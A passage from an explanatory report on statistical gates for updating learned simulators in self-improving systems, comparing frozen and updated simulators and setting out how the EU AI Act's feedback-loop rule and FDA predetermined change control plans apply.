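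The developer also has to decide how many wrongly accepted updates to tolerate over the system's life. *SGM* (2025) proposes a single error budget for all updates, which limits the chance of ever accepting a bad one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive update a smaller share of such a budget and keeps the old version when the evidence is unclear. It also corrects for how accepted updates change the data the system later encounters. Later updates need stronger evidence, so more good ones are rejected.

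*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (November 2026) takes a more permissive approach. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. At a limit of 10%, up to one in ten accepted updates could be harmful on average. That may be reasonable for changes that are easy to reverse, but it is harder to justify for a simulator whose errors influence which data the system collects next. TRUST was tested on question-answering and programming tasks, so its value for simulators is unknown.

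### Freezing the simulator or updating it

Freezing the simulator prevents bad updates, just as a gate that rejects every update would, and needs no test data for new versions. A frozen simulator's errors can't feed into a later version, and the developer can learn its weaknesses once and plan around them. Its accuracy can still fall as the world changes or the policy moves into new situations. In the ball-tossing experiment described earlier, the robot succeeded on 27% of throws with a frozen simulator and 40% with an updated one.

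The best interval between updates depends on how fast a frozen simulator deteriorates and how long a bad update goes unnoticed. Suppose its error rate rises by half a percentage point per month, and a good update reverses the rise. One candidate in ten is bad and adds five points of error until somebody notices. If the developer updates every m months, the average extra error is

0.25m + h/m,

where h is the expected harm from one update, in point-months. This is lowest at m = √(h/0.25).

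| | Bad updates last one month | Bad updates last one year |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1.4 months | 4.9 months |
| Gate that stops 80% of bad candidates | 0.6 months | 2.2 months |

A good gate and faster detection therefore both justify more frequent updates. The calculation leaves out the resources needed for testing, which favour longer intervals between updates, and assumes that all harm is temporary. An average error rate is the wrong basis for the decision if a single bad prediction could injure someone.

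For most physical systems, freezing the simulator during operation and retraining it offline, with an acceptance check before each release, is easier to justify than updating it continuously. Continuous updating makes more sense where outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, as with the terminal simulator whose wrong predictions the system discards. Freezing the simulator for years is hard to defend if the policy is still learning.

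### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the input for future operations. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

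The article sets no limit on the loop gain, no schedule for testing and no minimum share of real data. Developers choose the measures, but they must state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions for use. The article also doesn't define "biased", so it is unclear whether the rule covers an ordinary prediction error, such as overestimating how far every block slides.

The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, so an update can bring an older system under them. Older systems meant for public authorities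 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Different rules may apply to industrial robots, because the same regulation removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Updates can also require a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. In the Commission's text, *Article 43* requires one for a high-risk system after any "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128* of the same text, changes from continued learning don't count if the developer determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This gives developers a reason to describe future updates broadly at the start.

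CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, shows how an approved update can still cause problems. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to detect deterioration afterwards. The second model sets its alarm thresholds from the first model's scores. An update recalibrates the first model under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something different, so the second model may give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. Testing the two models together, with something like the pair check in RSI-Anything, could catch this problem, which testing each model alone would miss.

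### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned updates through predetermined change control plans, for which Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan when it seeks permission to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

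The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each modification, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

The protocol is in effect an update gate that the regulator reviews before the first update. The manufacturer proposes the modifications, tests and thresholds, and the FDA can refuse a plan it finds inadequate. The guidance is not binding, but a change outside an authorised plan may need a new application. Unlike Article 15, the plan carries no separate duty to address feedback loops, so a manufacturer whose risk score changes patients' treatment would have to address them through its data collection and testing.

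### Simulators that never leave the laboratory

Both sets of rules regulate the product, so their effect on a simulator depends on how the developer uses it. The table gives a plain reading of the rules for a product that is high-risk under the EU's AI Act or a medical device in the United States.

| Use of the simulator | EU rule on feedback loops | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the product, and still learning | Applies | Can cover the simulator's updates |
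| Only in training, for a policy that keeps learning after release | Applies to the product, so the developer must consider errors that enter through the simulator | Can cover the policy's updates, with the simulator as part of the retraining method |
| Only in training, for a policy that stays fixed after release | Does not apply | Not needed unless the manufacturer plans later changes |

A simulator in the last row can still create indirect duties for developers. The amended Act requires them to train high-risk systems on data that meet its quality criteria, which would probably apply to simulated rollouts used for training. The finished product must also be accurate and robust, however the developer trained it. But the EU's rule on feedback loops covers only learning that continues once the product is on the market or in service, so it would not apply to repeated retraining of the simulator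 on its own output before release.
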